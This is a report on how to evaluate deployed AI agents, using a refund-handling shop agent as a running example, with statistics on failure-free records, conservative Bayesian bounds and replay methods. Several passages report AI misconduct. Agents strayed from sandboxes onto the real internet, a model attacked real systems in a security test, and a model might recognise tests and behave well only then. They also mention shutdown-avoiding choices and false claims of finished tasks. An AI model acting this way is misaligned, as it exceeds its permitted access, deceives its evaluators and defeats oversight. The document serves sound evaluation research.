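# Evaluating deployed AI agents whose real-world actions cannot be sandboxed, replayed or halted

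## Why an action in the world is hard to evaluate

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages, changing a database or making payments. A chatbot's factual error misinforms its reader, but the same error may lead an agent to pay out money. Evaluating an agent means collecting evidence about what it does, so that a developer, a company or a regulator can decide what to let it do. With most software, that evidence comes from tests that anybody can repeat on a copy of the system as often as they like. Much of this becomes impossible once an agent works with real customers and live payment services, because the evaluator may be unable to isolate an action, replay it or halt it.

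The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, report no consensus among the experts at a workshop they held. Some definitions rest on tool use, others on planning or continual learning. Here, any system that uses tools counts as an agent, because the difficulty comes from the tools. A tool call is one request by an agent to a tool, and it is the smallest unit of action that people usually count. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe its most structured form, in which the call names an operation and its arguments, and the service receiving it can check who is asking, record the request and return a structured answer. An agent's log is the stored record of what it saw, wrote and did in an episode. A sandbox is an isolated copy of an environment. Actions in it have no effect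 outside it, and the evaluator can reset it.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up her order, tells a payment service to refund 60 dollars, marks the order as refunded in the shop's database, and emails her to say so. But the refund was a mistake, because the kettle came from another seller. How could the shop have found out beforehand that its agent makes this mistake, and how could it find out afterwards how often it does?

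### Isolation

The shop can copy its order database, replace the payment service with a dummy that returns "paid" without moving money, and route the email to an inbox that nobody reads. But it cannot copy the customer, and an action like the email is hard to isolate because its whole purpose is to affect outside people or services.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, recommends training and testing web agents on sandboxed copies of a site, mock back-ends or in dry-run modes, and reserving the live system for production. This is because agents explore during training, and one with access to a real "submit" button can trigger an irreversible action thousands of times overnight. The advice is sound, but it means that all the evidence gathered before release is about how the agent behaves in these test environments rather than in production.

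Zhu and Cai list what the copy leaves out: the affected people, changing terms of service, account recovery and institutional appeals. For the refund, the copy lacks the bank that flags the payment as suspicious and the customer who replies that she wanted a new kettle instead. A second model can play the customer, though Tabassi and colleagues consider current simulations of people poor proxies, since human behaviour does not reduce easily to a probabilistic model. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The gap is wider for some steps than for others, and it is very small for looking up an order, which a sandbox can reproduce almost fully.

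### Replay

Replaying an episode means running it again, exactly or approximately, to see whether the same agent or another one would act the same way. Three obstacles make this difficult, and a good sandbox removes only one of them.

One source of variation is chance inside the model. A language model writes a fragment of a word at a time, usually drawing each one at random from a set of likely fragments. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely fragment. In practice, even a temperature of zero does not make runs repeatable, because the output can vary with how the server groups incoming requests for processing (*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, 2026).

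*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's results vary between identical runs. It tested three open-weight models inside two different control programs on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times per configuration, for 60,000 runs in all. Scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, then followed different strategies. One model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. These figures come from coding tasks and fairly modest models, so they should not be applied to a refund agent, though its runs should be expected to diverge in the same way. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests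 agents on business software, reports a closer case, an expense reimbursement task on which two models tied on their best run but one could not reproduce its best.

Bjarnason and colleagues' result also shows why isolation and replay are different problems. Their tasks were self-contained coding problems that an evaluator can set up again from scratch, but the runs still diverged.

Outside a sandbox, the world also changes between one run and the next. After the refund, the order has a new status, so an agent given the same complaint again would be working with a different database. The shop can restore its database from a backup, but it cannot restore the payment service's earlier assessment of the customer's account. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower change, in which the information an agent can find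 online keeps growing, so the same live test is no longer comparable a year later. People also react to what has already happened, and a customer who has had one email from the shop will read a second one differently.

An approximate evaluation is usually still possible. The shop can give a new version of the agent the logged conversation up to just before the refund and ask it a hundred times what it would do next. This gives a fair picture of how the new agent would make that one decision, based on what a real customer wrote. The method fails at the first step where the new agent acts differently from the old one, because the log can't show how people would have responded. For example, it contains no reply to an email that the old agent never sent.

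### Halting

Halting means stopping an agent before an action, or a chain of actions, takes full effect. The obvious place to do this is the conventional program that holds the passwords and carries out the model's requests, because the model itself only produces requests. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) observes that ordinary measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection work on that program whatever the model writes. For example, the shop could hold every refund above 50 dollars until a clerk approves it.

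Even so, halting can fail in several ways. The action may finish before anyone can stop it. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and an email can be sent just as quickly. Zhu and Cai remark that asking for approval after an irreversible step is notification and no longer control. The activity may also be spread out. The shop's agent runs in hundreds of conversations at once, and closing one leaves the rest running. Finally, nobody may notice the problem in time, because a single generous refund looks like good service and the pattern only shows up in the quarterly accounts.

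Some activities are dangerous to stop. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps in check. Stopping a car in the fast lane of a freeway is also hazardous. The refund agent has a mild form of this problem. If it is stopped after making the payment but before updating the database, the order still looks unrefunded, and another copy of the agent may refund it again. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", which for this agent means stopping either before the payment or after the update.

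Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. That figure is a poor guide to how often stopping works, because harms that somebody caught early are probably less likely to enter such a database at all. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly the legal authority for deepfakes and fraud, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and agents.

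### How far undoing helps

If the shop could fully undo a refund and its email, none of the three constraints would bite very hard. It could test on live customers and put everything back, rerun from the restored state, and stop late without loss. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost, such as a sent email or a deleted record without a backup. (What share of agents' actions this covers is a matter for usage data.)

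Researchers disagree about which actions are irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, such as a database query; those with an exact inverse; those that can only be compensated for; and those for which even compensation is not feasible. They class a sent email as compensable, because a correction can follow it, and a settled payment as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, are stricter about the email. They say exact restoration requires that the earlier state was fully recorded, that it can be written back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A shop's message to a customer fails the last condition even if the shop can delete its own copy, so they put it in their least reversible class.

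Zhai and colleagues' view seems good enough for running a shop, where a polite correction usually settles things. But the stricter view is right for evaluating an agent, because a customer who has received a wrong email and then a correction is not back where she started and cannot serve as a fresh test case. Applying either scheme also takes judgment. When Sufi reviewed the pair's own draft labels with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched.

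Undoing an action can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's database experiments, removing a table that an agent had created also erased a row that somebody else had added later, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Similarly, a shop that restores last night's backup to cancel one refund loses this morning's orders. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues more generally that undo should refer to consequences, not commands. It also lists cancellation windows and message retraction among the means of recovery, which suggests that whether an action can be stopped or reversed depends heavily on design. For example, a mail server that holds outgoing messages for two minutes makes a very fast action stoppable.

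| Step | Copy it? | Rerun it? | Undo it? | Stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Yes, with little loss | Yes, on the copy | Nothing to undo | Rarely necessary |
| Return the money | Only with a dummy service | Only against the dummy | Perhaps, until the payment settles | Yes, if a clerk must approve it |
| Mark the order refunded | Yes | Yes, from a restored copy | Yes, unless others have since relied on it | Yes, but the refund stays half-finished |
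| Email the customer | The wording, not her reaction | The wording only | No, only correct it | Only before it leaves the server |

### The missing counterfactual

Suppose the customer got her money and never bought from the shop again. To tell whether the agent caused this, an evaluator would have to know what she would have done if the agent had offered a new kettle, or if a clerk had dealt with her. An outcome that would have followed if the agent had acted differently, or if someone else had acted in its place, is called a counterfactual. Even a perfect log lacks these outcomes because they never happened.

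A simulator can run both branches from the same starting point, and Zhu and Cai count such controlled counterfactuals among its chief merits, but the customers in both branches are simulated. The nearest substitute in live use is to assign many customers at random to the agent or to a clerk and compare the averages. This gives the average difference between the two, but not what would have happened to a particular customer under the alternative. Without random assignment, even the average difference may be misleading, because shops tend to give the agent the easy complaints.

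Safeguards also hide what would have happened without them. If a clerk blocks a refund, nobody learns whether the refund would have done harm or what the agent would have done next. Waghmare and Sufi faced this problem when they applied an approval rule to 2,158 recorded runs. They could count the calls that would have been sent to a person for approval, but a real refusal might have changed everything after it, so they drew no conclusion about harm prevented.

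### What the evidence has to support

Each constraint removes a particular kind of evidence. If an action cannot be isolated, the shop cannot run a harmless test whose result applies directly to the real action. It can still test parts of the task, such as whether the agent finds the right order, and observe live refunds. If an action cannot be replayed, the shop cannot compare two agents on exactly the same case or rerun a case with one thing changed. It still has logs and averages over many different cases. If an action cannot be halted, the shop cannot run a live trial in which a supervisor steps in before harm occurs. It must rely on small trials, with few customers and low sums, and on investigation afterwards.

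How much these losses matter depends on the claim. The easiest claim to support is that an agent can do something, which is what Kapoor and colleagues want live runs to show. One success is enough, even a messy one with some human help. A single failure is much weaker evidence that the agent can't do it, since the next attempt might succeed.

The outcome alone reveals little about why an agent did something. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for examining inputs, execution and outputs together. The log might show that the agent opened the wrong seller's returns policy just before the refund. That suggests a cause, but confirming it means running the case again many times with the right policy, which can't be done without replay.

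Measuring how often an agent errs requires counting both its errors and its exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an error could have occurred. Twelve wrong refunds would be alarming in a total of fifty but unremarkable in a million. Small error rates also add up. If each refund has a 0.99 probability of being correct and errors are independent, the probability that 100 refunds are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Copies of one model share weaknesses, however, so their errors may well cluster rather than occur independently.

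To tell whether the agent does better than an alternative, such as clerks or an older agent, evaluators need the alternative's rate on comparable complaints. A handful of live runs is not enough for this comparison because, as Kapoor and colleagues warn, results can vary more between runs than between agents. A randomised trial could show that the agent does better than the clerks even if nobody knows why.

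The hardest claim to support is that severe harm is rare. A sandbox leaves out many of the outside consequences that make a harm severe. A live record usually contains no severe harm, but how reassuring that is depends on how long the record is. An agent could process ten thousand refunds without a disaster and still have a disaster rate too high for a shop that processes millions.

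## Statistical theory: what a record without failures proves

A record without failures limits how high an agent's failure rate can plausibly be. Suppose that each of n actions fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n succeed is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. An evaluator therefore finds the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, and treats anything higher as implausible. That value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or equivalently n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful output.

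Suppose the shop's agent has made one million tool calls, of which 0.8% were irreversible, the share that Anthropic found among its customers' agents. None of these 8,000 actions did harm. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/8,000, or 0.0375%, about one harmful action in 2,700. Dividing by the full million would give a much lower bound of 0.0003%. That figure is correct per tool call, but it no longer applies if the shop gives the agent more payments to make and fewer orders to look up.

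The bound is looser than it may seem. At a rate of 3/n, a stretch of n actions contains three failures on average, so 8,000 clean actions cannot rule out a rate at which the next 8,000 would bring three harms. Nor does "95%" mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain, it means that if the rate were any higher, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance. Stricter confidence raises the numerator. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models on up to a million variants of a school mathematics problem, gives an upper bound of 0.00053% where a model made no errors at all. This is 5.3/n, the figure for a two-sided 99% interval. Failures raise it too: with one harm among the 8,000 actions, the 95% bound becomes 4.7/n, or 0.059%.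 (All this assumes that the evaluator looks once, at a point chosen in advance. Tests that allow continuous checking pay for it with wider bounds.)

To judge how far a clean record should move somebody who doubts the agent, Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other, and asks how much better the lower one explains the record. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, which is hardly any evidence. The shop's 8,000 clean actions are much stronger evidence, since they are about 55 times likelier under the lower rate. But if the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the same 8,000 actions would only move someone who thought the rates equally likely from 50% to 40% on the higher one. The rarer the harm, the weaker the evidence from a clean record, and below a certain rate a single observed harm is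 stronger evidence than the clean record. For 520 prompts and a rate of 0.01%, Kaur calculates that one harm carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

### Correlated failures

The rule of three treats the 8,000 actions as independent trials, but the shop runs many copies of one model with the same instructions and tools. If a supplier changes the format of its order records, every copy may misread them on the same day. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave the wrong reliability for the whole system.

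The standard correction, from survey statistics, is to divide the number of actions by the "design effect" to get an effective sample size. If actions come in clusters of size m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two actions in the same cluster, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With clusters of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 8,000 actions are then equivalent to about 734 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.0375% to about 0.41%.

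An example shows why such a weak correlation weakens the evidence so much. A fault might be absent from most clusters but spoil one action in ten wherever it is present, which gives a correlation of about 0.1. A cluster of 100 actions with this fault would almost certainly show it, so the record amounts to only 80 trials, one for each cluster. Eighty clean trials are consistent with the fault being present in up to 3.7% of clusters. Since a tenth of the actions in those clusters go wrong, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.37%.

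The design effect is only an approximation. It corrects the variance of an average, but the chance of seeing no failures also depends on how the failures bunch together. If the failure rate varies more smoothly from cluster to cluster, with the same correlation (a beta-binomial model), the bound is about 0.16%. A harder problem is that a record with no failures contains no information about how failures cluster, so the correlation of 0.1 has to come from another source, such as the pattern of the agent's minor errors.

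When failures do occur, they can cluster enough to change a conclusion. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when test cars from four companies in California dropped out of self-driving mode between 2017 and 2019. For two of the companies, the monthly counts varied two to three times as much as independent events would. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points if the events were independent. Allowing for the extra variation raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero.

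*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews why failures bunch in ordinary software. Inputs may drift into a region that the program handles badly and stay there for a while, outside conditions may get steadily harder, or a first failure may corrupt the program's internal state. The last happens to an agent that saves a false note to its memory and rereads it later.

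They also show that a clean record can eventually reduce how confident an assessor should be. Suppose the assessor can't exclude that the system is "sticky", meaning that it tends to stay in a good or a bad state once it is in one. A long run of successes could then mean either that failures are rare or that the system has been in its good state throughout. Even a low rate of independent failures makes a long enough clean run improbable, so at some point stickiness becomes the better explanation. A few isolated failures, each followed by normal operation, would have been evidence against stickiness, so in some scenarios the assessor would be more confident after seeing them than after seeing none.

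The worst case for an evaluator is a model that recognises a test and behaves well throughout. All the results then depend on that one strategy, as Kaur points out, so more trials of the same kind add very little evidence.

### Updates, new users and unnoticed failures

The failure rate also has to stay the same throughout the record. But developers replace models, shops connect new tools, and new customers make new kinds of requests, and any of these can change the rate. Pan and colleagues say that whenever the model, a prompt, a tool or a workflow changes, the affected parts need retesting because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. If the shop installs a new model after 6,000 of its 8,000 irreversible actions and discards the earlier record, it is left with 2,000 actions without a failure, which give a bound of 0.15%.

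Discarding the whole record after a small update seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old record still counts after an update to a driverless car. In their example, the old version's 69 million miles without a fatality, together with strong evidence from its design, are enough to support a claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the claim carries over and no further driving is needed. With 99% confidence that it is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. That is far more than the old version needed, because the old version started with strong evidence about its own design, while the assessor has only a belief that the new one is probably no worse. I expect most assessors would put a shop that installs a new model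 because of better benchmark scores closer to 80% than to 99%.

Unnoticed failures make an agent look safer than it is. A customer who receives a refund by mistake rarely complains. If the shop notices only half of its agent's harmful actions, the true rate may be twice the calculated bound, or 0.075%. If it notices one in ten, the rate may be 0.375%. The corrected bound is 3/(n × d), where d is the share of failures the shop notices. The shop can't calculate d from the record, but it can estimate it by planting known errors and counting how many its checks catch.

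*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers a related case, in which the assessor knows how many failures occurred but not which kind each one was. The cautious approach is to calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the kinds and use the lowest value. Two failures and two possible kinds, for example, give three splits. The lowest value can be zero, and in one worked example it stays at zero however many correct results follow.

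### Limits on proving very high reliability

Because the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, testing cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 about software on which lives depend, as did Littlewood and Strigini the same year. A common target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years on a thousand machines running at once.

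Butler and Finelli also considered getting around the problem by running several separately written programs and using a majority vote to override a faulty one. If two programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But showing that they fail independently takes about as much testing as showing the combined failure rate directly, and experiments had already found separately written programs failing on the same inputs. The same objection applies to using a second AI model to check the first, probably more strongly if both come from one developer.

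Littlewood and Strigini stated the limit more intuitively. An assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate and sees a system run for some period without failing should give roughly even odds that it will run that long again without a failure. For the shop, 8,000 clean actions justify about even odds that the next 8,000 will also be clean.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Putting p = 1.09 × 10^−8 into n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) shows that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

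That is the easy case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, evaluators would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. If a fleet is in fact 20% safer than human drivers, showing that it is safer takes about 5 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study because 77 are reported per 100 million miles, so the distance a fleet must drive without one is only a few million miles.

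Fleets can now drive some of these distances. Waymo counted 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. But Kalra and Paddock mainly objected to demanding the proof before release, and more driving after release doesn't answer that objection. Collecting that many miles requires putting the cars among the public whose safety is in question. A refund agent is easier to test, because it acts often and its ordinary mistakes cost little. The shop could collect 30,000 refunds without an error and so bound the rate of wrong ones at one in 10,000, but it could not use the same method for a failure that would bankrupt it.

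Larger tests help little when a harm is very rare. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 trials, a clean result on 100,000 trials shifts the odds by less than a factor of two towards a rate half as high. Trials that better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones help much more. Suppose a skilled attack succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe system and one time in ten against a safe one. One failed attack then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. For an agent, this favours staging situations that would expose a suspected fault over waiting for them to occur.

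### Conservative Bayesian inference

The impossibility arguments concern operating experience alone, but an assessor usually knows something else about the system. Bayesian inference can combine that knowledge with the operating record. The assessor states a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the record. But hardly any assessor can justify a whole distribution, and when the record contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the chosen prior.

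Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor makes one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than this goal". The method then considers every prior that agrees with the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Call the goal ε, the confidence in it θ, and the claim to be supported "the rate is at most p". With a clean record, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the claim is false but by so little that a clean record is as weak as possible as evidence against it. After n clean actions, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

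θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND problem, with a goal of cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs only 69 million fatality-free miles to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The table also shows the result for an assessor who starts out 50% confident, and the results of the same formula for the shop's 8,000 clean actions, with a goal of one harm in 100,000.

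| Confidence in the goal beforehand | Fatality-free miles needed to match human drivers | Bound from 8,000 clean actions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 0.010% |
| 50% | 273 million | 0.038% |
| 10% | 476 million | 0.065% |

At even odds, the results are almost the same as RAND's 275 million miles and the rule of three's 0.0375%. Everything the method saves therefore comes from the prior confidence, so the case for using it is only as strong as the evidence for that number. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They would also consider how often similarly verified systems later turned out to be free of faults.

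The shop has something comparable in the conventional program that holds the passwords and carries out the agent's requests. Engineers can verify that this program never pays out more than the price of the order. That supports strong confidence that the agent won't overpay, but none that it will refund the right order, because the model decides that. Language models also have no long history of verified predecessors. For most worries about agents, 90% confidence would be hard to defend.

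The basic method still assumes that actions are independent and the failure rate is constant, although Salako and Zhao have extended it to correlated actions. No amount of failure-free operation can support a claim stricter than the goal itself. The method also requires much more evidence once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, supporting a rate 20% below that of human drivers takes 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method. Salako and Zhao add that an assessor who starts with too little confidence shouldn't use the test, because even favourable results will eventually reduce that confidence.

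The word "conservative" can also mislead. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) stresses that the least favourable prior is not what the assessor believes, and that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim being assessed and on what was observed. A prior chosen to assess whether the failure rate is below p may give an overoptimistic estimate of the expected rate.

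### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Counting failures treats every success alike, although some came closer to failure than others. A language model's output is partly random, so an evaluator can measure how close a successful response came to failure by giving the model the same prompt many times and estimating the probability of a bad response.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures at a scale nobody has tested. They estimate the probability that each prompt in a sample produces the unwanted behaviour, and keep the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that under fairly general conditions a suitable transformation of these values rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives the highest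 probability to expect among, say, a hundred times as many prompts.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true value. To test actions, they gave a model thousands of different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that answering a multiple-choice question is very different from acting as an agent. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and always used the same kind of prompts in the small sample and the large one. The method doesn't account for changes in what users ask for.

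The shop could use this idea by rerunning the refund decision many times from each logged conversation. Ranking the conversations by how often the agent chooses a wrong refund would show which came closest to failure and how fast the worst error rates rise as the number of conversations grows. The results would apply only to the refund decision.

Direct sampling takes a very large number of samples when the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000 or less. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce that number. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that often produces harmful answers, and sample from that version. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability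 that the unsafe version would. 500 of these weighted samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would most likely contain no harmful answers.

Their results also suggest that one harmless response proves little. When they took only the most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Innocent rewording also had a large effect. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a paraphrase raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. This is a problem for any bound derived from a fixed set of prompts, because real users will phrase their requests differently.

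The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering. Extending it to a conversation requires a simulated user, and the estimate's statistical weights multiply across turns, which tends to make the estimate erratic for a long task.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those a very long answer, and so on for four steps, the final probability is one in 10,000, but each step is easy to estimate. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long output. A shop might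 use the same method in a sandbox to estimate how often an agent wrongly pays out very large sums. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

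## Sandbox tests, replays and simulated deployments

Most evidence about an agent before its release comes from tests in which its actions affect nobody. In a sandbox, a shop can give its refund agent the same complaint about a broken kettle ten thousand times, reset the database after each run and lose no money. It can also test situations that are rare in real use, such as two orders under the same name or a payment service that fails halfway through a refund.

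A sandbox test lacks the real customer and the bank, and it is usually too short to catch some late failures. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a report by Irregular, which builds security tests for AI developers, describes agents that strayed from a simulated network onto the real internet in 2026. They usually strayed late, often hundreds of steps into a run, so a test that stopped after fifty steps would have missed those failures.

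*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a rule for how strongly a sandbox result can support a claim. The paper uses "sandbox" broadly, to mean any bounded and monitored experiment, including supervised trials in the real world. An assessor lists every kind of support the claim needs, such as repeatability, realistic services or containment, and grades the evidence for each as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim's grade can be no higher than the lowest grade on the list, so excellent repeatability cannot make up for leaving out a bank that the claim depends on.

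One of their examples concerns WebArena and ToolSandbox, two public test environments in which agents operate websites and tools. Results there are easy to observe and repeat, but they provide no evidence about whether an agent with a real account can be contained. The claim that the agent uses real accounts safely therefore gets the grade "absent". The results support only the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the authority it had in the sandbox. The rule doesn't give a probability of safety, and its grades depend heavily on which supports the assessor considers necessary. It is still useful for the shop, whose sandbox can provide strong evidence that the agent finds the right order but hardly any that customers get fair treatment.

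### Four kinds of replay

Logs of real episodes include some of what a sandbox leaves out, because real customers wrote part of them. People use "replay" to mean at least four different ways of using a log.

The simplest way to use an old agent's log is to read it. The log shows what the agent did, including failures that nobody had thought to test for. Reading it doesn't involve rerunning anything, so the log can't show how a new agent would behave and can only supply test cases for that agent.

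An evaluator can also run the agent through the episode again while a program answers each tool call from the log. A request for the kettle order, for example, returns the record as it stood in March. This method is inexpensive and safe, and it is good for finding faults in the conventional program around the model. It fails at the first call that isn't in the log, such as when the new agent searches by email address and the old one used the order number. A call that is in the log can cause a worse problem, because the recorded answer may be out of date. If the new agent issues the refund before looking up the order, the recorded answer still shows the order as unrefunded, and the agent may refund it again because of a fault in the replay.

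Regenerating from a fixed point avoids this problem because the agent has less to generate. The shop, for example, could give a new agent a logged complaint and ask only for its next step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the method in 2026 to study why one of its models had attacked real systems during a security test. Researchers inserted a reminder of the task's limits shortly before a harmful action. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the transcript, and in 40% when three of the model's own steps followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

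This method's weakness is that the new model starts in a situation it did not create. Anthropic gave the same transcripts to newer models, which mostly chose less harmful next steps, but it cautions that one step in the middle of another model's work does not reliably show how they would behave from the start. A careful agent might never have got into that position, or might have got into a worse one.

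To see more than one step, an evaluator can continue the episode with simulated tools, with another model writing the answers that the tools would have given. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model broke off its attack when it recognised that the target was real, which looked like good judgment. When Anthropic restarted the episode from that point with simulated tools, the model broke off only about 5% of the time. This kind of replay gradually becomes less reliable, because each invented answer adds to a history that never happened, and the log constrains the answers less as the new path moves away from the recorded one.

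### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

Regenerating a single step is a crude method, but on enough conversations it produces a forecast that somebody can check. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Their method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent real conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
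2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and count how often it occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including forbidden content, such as hate speech, and dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results cover a chatbot that sometimes uses tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecast before looking at any outcomes,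 but did so after the release because it had improved the method in the meantime.

Deployment Simulation was good at predicting whether a large change would be up or down. In 13 cases, the real rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing test, a collection of real prompts that had provoked earlier models into misbehaving. Three of the existing test's six misses concern extremist content, where it had recorded no failures by any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the gap is much smaller, at 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. But those misses still count against the existing test, because it failed to predict a more than fivefold rise in the real rate of extremist content with GPT-5.4.

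Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)], where K is the number of misbehaving responses among N real ones. A forecast scores badly if it makes the real count improbable. They had predicted that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the prediction (p-value = 0.66).

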